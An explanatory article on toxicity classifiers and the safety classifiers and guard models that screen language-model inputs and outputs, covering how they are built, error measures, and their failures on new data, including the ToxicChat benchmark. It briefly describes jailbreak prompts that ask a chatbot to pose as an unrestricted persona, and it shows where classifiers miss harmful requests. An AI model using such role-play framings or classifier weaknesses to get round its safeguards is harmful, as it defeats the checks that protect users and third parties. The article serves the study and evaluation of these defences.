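# What the failures of toxicity classifiers imply for safety classifiers around language models

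## What toxicity classifiers and language-model safety classifiers do

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores a piece of text by how likely people are to judge it toxic. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives the most widely used definition of toxicity, which is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable commenting that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. News sites and forums wanted such a score because they received more comments than their staff could read.

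Classifiers are now also used with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A safety classifier is any classifier that screens a language model's training data, inputs or outputs for content that a policy forbids. The policy is a written definition of what to flag, usually a list of categories such as harassment, sexual content involving minors or help with weapons. A toxicity classifier can therefore serve as a safety classifier whose policy has only one category, toxicity.

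### How people make one

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives an unusually full account of the process. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw. Their label was "personal attack", which is narrower than toxicity, but later builders followed the same steps.

The researchers began with 63 million comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments contained attacks, too few for a model to learn much from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. About 17% of these contained attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set, more than ten times their share of the random sample.

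At least ten online crowd-workers, who had each passed a short test, then labelled each comment. They disagreed a good deal. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually combine such judgments into one label by majority vote. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of raters who called a comment an attack, so seven out of ten became 0.7. Models trained this way were better, even at predicting the majority vote.

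Training adjusts the model's parameters until its scores come close to the labels. The Wikipedia model was simple and used counts of short character sequences. Most later builders instead take a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the labelled examples. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, pretrained their model on general web text mixed with about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records.

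The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because it made the number of false alarms equal the number of missed attacks, which suited their aim of estimating how common attacks are, but moderators have other needs. According to a copy of Jigsaw's guidance kept by the software project ModsysML, a site with few moderators might publish everything that scores below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend the most time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classification is uncertain.

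### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website's software sends it a comment over the internet and gets back a toxicity score and, on request, scores for related attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

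Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw built the main English model. Crowd-workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Their instructions differed slightly from the public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions let a rater call a comment toxic on either ground, so the labels cover more than the definition does.

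Jigsaw labelled a training comment 0.6 if six of ten raters had called it toxic, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). The score therefore estimates how readers will react. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. Researchers also disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce toxic text, treats it as one on the ground that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70 in 100 texts with a score of 0.7 should be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not.

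Both claims can be true, since calibration holds only for the mix of comments it was done on, but for ordinary traffic the objection is correct. Suppose that a score of 0.9 means exactly a 90% chance of toxicity on the half-toxic set. In a comment section where one comment in a hundred is toxic, and where the toxic and harmless comments are otherwise like those in the set, Bayes' rule gives a comment with that score about an 8% chance of being toxic.

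Conversation AI, the research group behind the service, warned that its early models would miss new kinds of toxicity and wrongly flag comments that resembled earlier toxic ones. It recommended against using them to moderate without human review. Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026 and stop taking new usage requests in February 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which lists falling demand for a standalone tool among the reasons. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement, which makes the shutdown difficult for the many researchers who came to depend on the scores.

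### Three places around a language model

Jigsaw built Perspective for conversations between people. Its head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that developers had begun to run the training data and output of language models through Perspective. The third place to apply a classifier is the user's input.

A classifier applied to the training corpus acts as a pretraining filter, removing texts before a language model learns from them. A developer who later regrets a deletion has to train the model again to undo it. Classifiers on the input and output check every message while the model is in use.

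Suppose a user types into a chatbot: "My ex has blocked my number. Write her a text from a new one that will make her afraid to ignore me." Before the message reaches the language model, the deployer (the company that runs the chatbot) passes it through an input classifier. The policy forbids threats and harassment, and the threshold is 0.5. The message, which contains no insult or explicit threat, scores 0.3 and goes through to the model.

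The language model then produces a reply. It might decline without a separate classifier being involved, because developers also train the models themselves to refuse some requests. Suppose it complies and writes a courteous note that mentions the woman's street and the hour she gets home from work. Before showing the note to the user, the software sends it and the request to the output classifier. The pair scores 0.8, so the user sees a stock apology instead of the note. A classifier for toxicity alone might well have let the note pass, since nothing in it is rude.

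Many of the classifiers in these two positions are guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned on labelled prompts and replies to act as safety classifiers. Examples are Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the deployer can supply the policy as text alongside the message, but *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that Perspective's users have to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

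Large developers combine several of these safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three protections against cyber misuse of the company's GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, safety classifiers, and a search for abuse that runs separately from the conversation. Some of the classifiers take as input the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply, instead of text. OpenAI also extends output classification beyond replies to the model's reasoning and the actions it takes with software tools, and these classifiers can halt a task midway.

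### Counting the errors

Every classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and the standard measures count them in different ways. The invented figures below describe one classifier at one threshold, applied to 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful.

| Invented counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

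- **Base rate**: the share of all messages that are harmful, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- **Recall**: the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **False positive rate**: the share of harmless messages that it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%.
- **Precision**: the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 40 of 78, or about 51%.
- **F1**: a single figure that combines precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.63. It is high only when both are high.

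Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is 95.2% here. A program that flagged nothing would score 95%, so people who work on rare harms seldom rely on accuracy.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 40 others, so its precision falls from 51% to about 9%. Anyone who tests a classifier on a collection rich in harmful examples and then deploys it on traffic where harm is rare should expect this kind of drop.

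Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the classifier's performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On English comments drawn from Perspective's own traffic, Lees and colleagues report AUCs of 0.974 for the existing service and 0.977 for the larger version of their new model.

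A classifier with figures like these can still make many mistakes, as the Wikipedia study shows. Wulczyn and colleagues' model had an AUC of about 0.97 on a test set in which half the comments came from the blocked users. On ordinary comments, at the threshold of 0.425, its precision was 0.63, its recall was 0.63 and its false positive rate was 0.0034. In 100,000 comments including 900 attacks, the model would catch roughly 570 attacks, miss 330 and flag 340 harmless comments. More than a third of its flags would be wrong, even though it would flag only about one harmless comment in 300.

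Deployers also need to choose a threshold, which they can't do from the AUC alone. *RealToxicityPrompts* used a toxicity threshold of 0.5. In guidance copied by ModsysML, Jigsaw recommends 0.9 or 0.95 to researchers who filter data, reasoning that low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Two teams using the same classifier can therefore report quite different amounts of toxicity.

### Acting on a flag

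A flag has no effect until a deployer attaches a consequence to it. The software can block the message, return a refusal, pass the request to a stricter model, or queue it for human review. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a service that returns the flag and the score and leaves the response to the customer. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company combines automated detection with human review to block child sexual abuse material. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses more often for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A wrong flag harms someone who did nothing harmful. OpenAI concedes that its checks on Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive computer security. An early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, which penalizes people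 for saying who they are. Vasserman warned that the same error in a pretraining filter can leave a language model with too little text about them. When the classifier misses something, the person hurt is usually outside the conversation, like the woman in the invented example, who never used the chatbot and cannot appeal. The deployer chooses the threshold but bears only part of the harm from either kind of error.

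## Why abuse detectors fail on new data, and the argument from that record

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. From 2018 onwards, several research teams tested abuse detectors on datasets that other people had built, and the detectors did worse, often much worse.

### The record

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained the same simple text classifier (FastText) on each of six public datasets and tested each version on the other five. They merged the datasets' categories into two, abusive and not abusive. They measured performance by macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 for abusive texts and the F1 for all other texts, here multiplied by 100. Giving every text the more common label would score between about 37 and 47 on these datasets, so a score in the fifties is poor. The averages below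 are simple means of the published scores.

| Training dataset | Source of the texts | Score on the same dataset | Average on the other five | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 88.2 | 69.7 | 60.3 |
| Founta | Twitter | 87.3 | 69.4 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 83.3 | 65.6 | 60.2 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 80.5 | 58.4 | 53.0 |
| Warner | Mixed | 71.8 | 54.9 | 49.3 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

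Every version scored lower on new data, by between 8 and 22 points on average, but differences in platform don't explain the losses. The Kaggle version, trained on Wikipedia comments, scored 85.8 on Founta's tweets, only 1.5 points below the version trained on those tweets. The Waseem version, although trained on tweets, scored 60.9 on the same test.

Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference to how the examples were gathered. Kaggle, Founta and Razavi each began as a random sample topped up with likely abuse, the method Wulczyn and colleagues had used at Wikipedia. The other three were built around particular topics. Waseem and Hovy, for instance, searched Twitter for words that tend to appear alongside abuse. But the datasets that began as random samples also contain blunter abuse. About 76% of the abusive texts in Founta include a word from a list of abusive terms, against 44% in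 Waseem and 33% in Kumar. Blunt abuse is easier to recognise in any dataset, so we can't tell from these six how much of the better transfer comes from the sampling.

Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) tested four kinds of classifier on nine datasets in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, and their result fits this doubt. Classifiers of toxic, abusive or offensive language generalized better to other datasets than classifiers of hate speech, which people more often express without a telltale word.

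A stronger pretrained model narrowed the gap only slightly. Yin and Zubiaga's (2021) review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reports that BERT, a widely used pretrained language model of the time, lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-averaged F1 when researchers trained it on one of four Twitter datasets and tested it on another. The review also found no agreement on what makes a good training set. Some studies attributed better transfer to a high proportion of abusive posts, but the two datasets that transferred best in Wiegand and colleagues' work had the lowest proportions.

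Some of the published scores were too high even for the original data. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-ran two systems whose makers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 on the Waseem dataset. One team had computed its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test examples. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these errors lowered the scores to 73 and 80. On another Twitter dataset, from the 2019 SemEval competition, both systems scored about 47 and caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Faulty testing therefore accounted for about 15 to 20 points of the roughly 46-point drop, and the change of data accounted for the rest.

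All these tests compare one artificial collection with another. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead sampled randomly from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, excluding retweets. They took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The team tested open hate speech classifiers, Perspective's identity-attack score and two general-purpose language models. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only when the classifier ranks hateful texts near the top. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of test sentences that probe known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

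Some of the drop from 40% to 9.4% comes from the lower base rate of hate. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision close to the base rate, which is 0.7% here and far higher in most academic datasets. The study's figures on human review depend less on the base rate, and they are also discouraging. If moderators read the 1% of tweets that the best available model scored highest, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English.

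### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A classifier can score lower on new data because of the labels, the texts, the features it relies on, or the share of harmful items. These causes have different remedies, so a developer needs to test for each one while keeping the others as constant as possible.

Abuse detectors can fail on new data because of a definition mismatch, where two datasets use the same label for different things. Yin and Zubiaga compare the instructions that annotators received. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it used a sexist or racial slur, whereas Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that an offensive word was not enough by itself. The SemEval dataset covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so a classifier that flags a tweet attacking gay people is right on Davidson's dataset and wrong on SemEval's. Merging categories, as Wiegand and colleagues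 did, does not resolve such disagreements.

Researchers sometimes create the mismatch themselves by using a classifier built for a related but different purpose. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. The F1 never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Adjusting the threshold cannot help much when the classifier estimates toxicity and the researcher wants to measure incivility.

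A developer can test for a mismatch in definitions by having people relabel the new texts under the policy that governed the training data, then scoring the same classifier again. Because only the labels change, any improvement comes from the definition. Relabelling can also change the share of harmful items, so recall and false positive rates are better for this comparison than precision. The test would be informative for *HateDay*, where merely offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in the average sample. Tonneau and colleagues count these tweets as errors, but a portion would be correct detections under the looser rules of some training sets.

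The texts can also change while the definition stays fixed. People misspell insults to get past filters, or give ordinary words such as "Skype" a hateful meaning. In one comparison that Yin and Zubiaga describe, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the abusive Wikipedia comments that the classifiers missed and in 43% of the missed tweets. These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for the abuse that the classifiers caught.

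The targets of abuse also differ between academic datasets and real tweets. Political hatred made up as much as 66% of the hate in a single *HateDay* sample, Germany's, but academic datasets contain little of it. In 10 of the 12 samples, tweets attacking people over politics were over-represented among the hateful tweets that detectors missed. Detection was better where the targets in the academic datasets resembled those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Twelve samples are few, however, and India complicates the result. Its targets matched relatively closely and it had the highest average precision, 42.9%, but it also had the highest rate of hate, 1.7%, which raises average precision regardless of how well the targets match.

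If unfamiliar text causes the errors, they should cluster in texts whose vocabulary and targets were rare in the training data. They should also become less frequent when the developer labels some of the new texts under the old definition and adds them to the training set. The clustering is better evidence, because shortcut errors occur on words that were common in training, while adding new examples can reduce both kinds of error.

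A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what makes the text harmful. Training strengthens any feature that helps separate the two labels, and in many datasets words that name a group appear more often in abusive text than in the rest. In Warner's dataset, only 14% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts. A classifier can lower its training error on such data by raising the score of any text that contains the word. Perspective's early mistake of scoring "I am a gay man" as toxic shows how a shortcut can produce an error. If "gay" has acquired a similar weight, it raises the sentence's score, and the other four words are too ordinary to lower it again.

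Swear words can work in the same way. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, like someone swearing with joy at getting a job, and Perspective rated all 18 toxic. Words about a topic can also have this effect. The Waseem dataset contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "sport" predict abuse in it. When Wiegand and colleagues ran a classifier trained on that dataset on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

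A classifier may learn to recognise authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. When Arango and colleagues split the same dataset so that no author appeared in both the training and test portions, the macro-averaged F1 of the two systems fell to 44 and 35. Some of that fall may be due to topic rather than writing style, because prolific authors have favourite subjects and a split by author also changes the topics somewhat.

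The cleanest test for a shortcut changes only the suspected feature, for example by replacing "gay" with "tall" to see whether the score drops. An earlier experiment that Piedras and colleagues describe did the reverse. It inserted one swear word into "You are great", and the score from an old version of Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82. A developer who suspects particular words can also delete them from the whole dataset and retrain. Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the Waseem data, and the F1 on that same dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing instead the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find the tweets lowered it to 76.3. Neither experiment involves new data, a new definition or a different share of abuse.

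A lower base rate, by contrast, reduces precision, and with it F1 and average precision, but not recall or the false positive rate. A developer can test for this by removing harmful examples from the old test set until their share matches the new data. If the classifier then scores the same on both sets, the change in base rate is enough to explain the drop. Reducing the academic datasets to 0.7% hate would show how much of the drop in *HateDay* comes from the base rate alone.

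When the share of harmful texts changes, the harmless texts change too. Most random tweets are bland, which should keep false alarms down. But the tweets that classifiers most readily confuse with hate are offensive ones, and these outnumbered hateful tweets by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the Waseem dataset by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's collection. The F1 for hateful tweets in SemEval rose from about 21 for both systems to 53 for one and 62 for the other, and they attribute the gain to the better spread of authors. But their changes also raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%. The retrained systems flagged far more tweets, both hateful and harmless, including 58% of the harmless SemEval tweets in one case and about two-thirds in the other.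 A program that flagged every tweet in SemEval would have an F1 of 59 for the hateful class. So most of the gain probably came from flagging more tweets, and rather little from recognizing hate better.

### The argument about safety classifiers

Set out in premises, the argument from this record to the classifiers around language models runs as follows.

1. Toxicity classifiers lose much of their measured accuracy on data from elsewhere.
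2. The causes are general and do not depend on insults being the target.
3. Developers build safety classifiers for language models in the same way, by training a model to reproduce the labels on a collection of examples.
4. The inputs that safety classifiers meet differ from their training data and keep changing.

Therefore the benchmark scores of safety classifiers overstate their accuracy in use.

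The conclusion does not include an estimate of how much accuracy would be lost, and each premise is open to objection. First, the loss is uneven. The Kaggle and Founta versions lost less than four points on each other's data, so a classifier trained on broad enough data might lose little.

The claim that these failures have general causes is based on studies of insults and hate speech, where certain words stand out and people disagree about definitions. Other harms may not share those features. Help with a dangerous technical task, for example, can be entirely polite.

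A deployer can respond that, even if inputs keep moving away from the training data, it sees its own traffic and can keep labelling new examples and retraining. Most of the academic teams had a fixed dataset and did not do this.

The most serious objection is that developers build guard models from far more capable language models than they used for the detectors of 2019. A model trained on a great deal of ordinary writing about gay people, football and swearing should be less likely to treat any of them as a sign of abuse.

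The evidence is mixed. Piedras and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a few labelled examples in its prompt and compared it with Perspective on 250 sentences. GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.61 and Perspective 0.08. But they had written most of the sentences to evade Perspective, and on 1,000 examples from an established hate speech benchmark, GPT-3 scored only slightly higher, at 0.52 to Perspective's 0.48. GPT-3 also labelled 83% of the harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

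In *HateDay*, general-purpose language models did worse than the best dedicated classifiers. Averaged over all the test sets, Aya 23 had an average precision of 32.4%, and Llama 3.1 performed about as well. The best open classifiers trained on labelled hate speech reached 41.1%, and Perspective reached 44.3%. But Tonneau and colleagues used small versions of both language models, with 8 billion parameters, and gave them a single prompt and no training for the task. A guard model is a pretrained language model that has also been trained on labelled examples, so neither comparison shows how well one would do.

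More capable models could plausibly make fewer of the errors that come from unfamiliar text and shortcuts. They can't change the base rate, and even a model that applied its developer's policy perfectly would score badly against labels written under a different policy.

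## Toxicity classifiers applied to chatbot conversations

The studies described so far trained abuse detectors on one collection of public posts and tested them on another. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used messages that people typed to a chatbot to test detectors trained on public posts. Their dataset is a random sample of messages sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It contains 10,166 prompts, each the opening message of a conversation. The team removed personal details, very short messages and the few messages that were not in English.

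Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using a definition from a 2019 competition on offensive social media posts. To save work, they ran a first batch of 7,599 prompts through Perspective and accepted the 4,668 that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading them. They labelled the other 2,931 by hand, then a further 2,756 to enlarge the test data. In the finished dataset, 7.1% of the prompts are labelled toxic. These include jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, which have an extra label and make up 1.75% of the dataset.

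### The results in 2023

Lin and colleagues used half of the prompts for training and half for testing. They set Perspective's threshold at 0.7, the value recommended on its website, and used the yes-or-no output of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that screens text for developers. They also tested two open models, HateBERT, built from posts in banned Reddit communities, and ToxDectRoBERTa, trained on tweets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on different datasets and averaged five runs for each. All the figures below are percentages.

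| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
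| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The test half of the dataset contained roughly 360 toxic prompts. Perspective's percentages correspond to about 11 flagged prompts, 10 of them toxic. OpenAI's endpoint caught about 43 toxic prompts. HateBERT flagged so many prompts that its precision was lower than the share of toxic prompts in the dataset, so flagging prompts at random would have been slightly more precise.

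Training on ToxicChat itself beat every alternative by at least 20 points of F1. Combining the six older datasets did not help much, and the combination scored below two of them. One reason may be that the six included a set of movie reviews, which isn't a toxicity dataset. A model trained on the reviews alone caught no toxic prompts. The best of the six, ConvAbuse, comes from conversations with three earlier chatbots, which suggests that a similar setting matters more than the amount of data. But the ConvAbuse score varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

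### How a prompt differs from a comment

Any harm a comment does comes from its wording and affects the people who read it or the people it describes. The harm in a chatbot prompt lies mostly in what the user wants the chatbot to produce. One user may politely ask how to read a flatmate's email, while another swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet and wants only a working formula. Comment classifiers mainly learn to detect rudeness, but a request's politeness does not indicate whether it is harmful.

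In one ToxicChat jailbreak, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be an unrestricted chatbot called "Peebo". In another, a user tells it that it is the real Stephen King and may swear as much as it likes. Neither message insults anyone or would drive a reader out of a discussion, so Perspective was right to pass both by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Perspective's recall on the jailbreaks was 1.2%, which probably means it caught a single prompt. Part of that low recall comes from Lin and colleagues using a different definition from Jigsaw's.

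*ExpGuard* (2026) found a more extreme case with harmful prompts and replies from specialized domains. OpenAI's moderation service never scored an F1 above 2, while NVIDIA's guard model, Aegis-Guard, never scored below 77. On ToxicChat, *ExpGuard* reports an F1 of 25.4 for the OpenAI service, close to the 2023 figure.

How harmful a prompt is also depends on how the chatbot responds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label the same prompts as unsafe to make sure they are blocked. People who label comments don't face this choice, because a comment can do harm without a reply.

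### Weak points in the test

The 2.7% recall depends heavily on the threshold of 0.7. In a trial on 720 prompts, Lin and colleagues found that prompts with higher Perspective scores were more likely to be toxic. At the screening threshold of 0.04, Perspective would have caught 47 of the 48 toxic prompts they counted, but it would also have flagged about 39% of all prompts, and only about one in six of the flagged prompts was toxic. The team found no threshold that separated toxic prompts well from the rest. The paper doesn't report an AUC, which would have measured how well the scores ranked toxic prompts above non-toxic ones.

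Using Perspective to choose which prompts people labelled biases the results in its favour. People never labelled the toxic prompts it scored lowest, so those don't count among its misses. The trial suggests that this loses about 1 toxic prompt in 48, but with so few examples the true share could be as high as 1 in 10, which would make Perspective's real recall even lower. The screening is a bigger problem for later, better classifiers. Perspective would tend to score a politely worded harmful request near zero, so a classifier that catches one is marked as having made a false positive.

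The labels are the four researchers' own judgments. The researchers agreed on 96% of the trial prompts, but two people who each flagged 7% of the prompts at random would agree about 87% of the time. More importantly, a model trained on ToxicChat learns these four people's idea of toxicity along with the vocabulary of prompts. The gap between 28.4 for Jigsaw comments and 72.1 for ToxicChat therefore reflects a difference in definition as well as a difference in text. The random split may widen the gap further, because jailbreak prompts tend to circulate as templates and near-copies could have ended up in both the training and test halves.

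The sample also covers only two weeks of one free demo, when chatbots were new. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from ChatGPT or Bard would have been more representative. The 7.1% rate applies to Vicuna's early users and can't be generalized to all chatbots, since other collections of chats give different rates.

Even so, the two commercial services performed poorly. At their recommended or built-in settings, they missed at least 88% of what four careful readers considered toxic, and the screening error made Perspective look better than it was. It is also safe to conclude that a modest number of labelled prompts was more useful than a similar number of labelled comments. It remains unclear how much of the difference comes from the move to chat and how much from the new definition.

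### Comment classifiers on model output

*RealToxicityPrompts* and many other studies have used Perspective to score text written by language models. The DeepMind paper *Characteristics of Harmful Text* argues that this falls outside the uses Jigsaw intended for the classifier, which were to assist human moderators, give commenters feedback on their own writing and organise discussions.

The paper also objects that comments and model output call for different standards. Perspective's definition of harm focuses on readers who might leave a discussion, while many tests of language models concern harm to the people a text describes. Moderation tools have to weigh harm against the commenter's freedom of speech, which a language model does not have. Readers may also react differently to the same words when they come from a machine. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur for use among themselves,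 but a chatbot cannot belong to the group, whatever persona it adopts.

Longer text is also difficult to classify because one sentence can change the meaning of another. The paper gives the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence looks violent on its own but harmless after the first. A classifier that reacts strongly to single words could rate a long reply as toxic because of one word, even when the rest of the reply shows that the word is harmless. The paper also mentions a sign that Perspective has trouble with unfamiliar text: books in DeepMind's training corpus received higher toxicity scores on average than text closer to Perspective's training data, such as news and Wikipedia. This is weak evidence, because characters in novels do insult and threaten each other.

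A classifier's good results on comments are not evidence that it will do well on model output. Perspective's scores for model output may still be correct, since an insult from a chatbot is still an insult. A team that wants to rely on the scores would have to compare them with human labels on its own model's replies.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's reply can help identify a toxic prompt, since a refusal suggests a harmful request. A RoBERTa model given only Vicuna's replies predicted the toxicity of the prompts with an F1 of 63.3. Using the reply along with the prompt raised F1 from 72.1 to 72.6, which is within the variation between runs. Because the labels described the prompts, the experiment does not measure how well a classifier can recognise a harmful reply.

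### Guard models on the same prompts

Guard models do far better on ToxicChat than the tools of 2023. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores of 51.3 for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 70.8 for WildGuard, 72.9 for the largest ShieldGemma, 75.6 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, and 82.8 for the two larger sizes of the Qwen team's own guard. The RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1. WildGuard nearly matches that, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard slightly exceed it, and the Qwen guard exceeds it by more than 10 points. Llama Guard 4 scores only about halfway between the Jigsaw-trained model and the one trained on ToxicChat.

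Qwen3Guard's lead depends heavily on what it counts as unsafe. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the user decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe. The score of 82.8 comes from counting it as safe. With the stricter setting, the same 4-billion-parameter model scores 69.5, and an earlier version trained without the middle category scored 71.1. The Qwen team attributes the difference to ToxicChat's permissive labels. On Aegis, a dataset with stricter labels, the model scores about 15 points lower with the lenient setting than with the stricter one. A deployer has to choose a setting before seeing any labels, so a figure near 70 is a fairer estimate of how well the model would do on prompts like ToxicChat's.

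Other teams' measurements agree only in part. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for running language models, retested several guards and came within half a point of the Qwen team's scores for Llama Guard 4 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 74.0 in the same test. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports macro-averaged F1, and its best guard, a newer one from NVIDIA, reached 0.85. Harmless prompts are so common in ToxicChat that the F1 for them is close to 0.98, so an average of 0.85 implies an F1 of roughly 0.72 for toxic prompts.

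Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) got much lower figures in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. The fifteen guards they tested scored between 18 and 61, with Llama Guard 4 at 26 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 58. They caution that an unexpectedly low score may reflect how their software adapts to each guard. They also scored the guards on all 5,083 prompts in the test half, so some flags on prompts that only Perspective had cleared may count as false alarms. That could explain some of the difference, but probably not a halving of Llama Guard 4's score.

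High scores would mean less if the guards had trained on ToxicChat, which has been public since 2023, but for most guards it is hard to tell whether they did. The Qwen team describes 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, but names no source datasets when explaining how it collected them. Stepanov and Smechov name two public datasets among their sources, neither of them ToxicChat. Oblakov and colleagues searched their own training data and found 3.2% of ToxicChat's prompts in it. Leakage on that scale matters little, since removing the overlapping prompts from the test changed their guard's F1 by less than two points.

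In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled samples from nine safety datasets under a single list of categories, using three language models and, where those disagreed, human judges. They fine-tuned several guards on seven of the datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and a set from OpenAI. Four guards scored 90 to 91 on new examples from the seven training datasets, but between 37 and 66 on the held-out datasets. Because the same procedure produced all the labels, a mismatch in definitions is a less likely explanation here than in the 2023 study.

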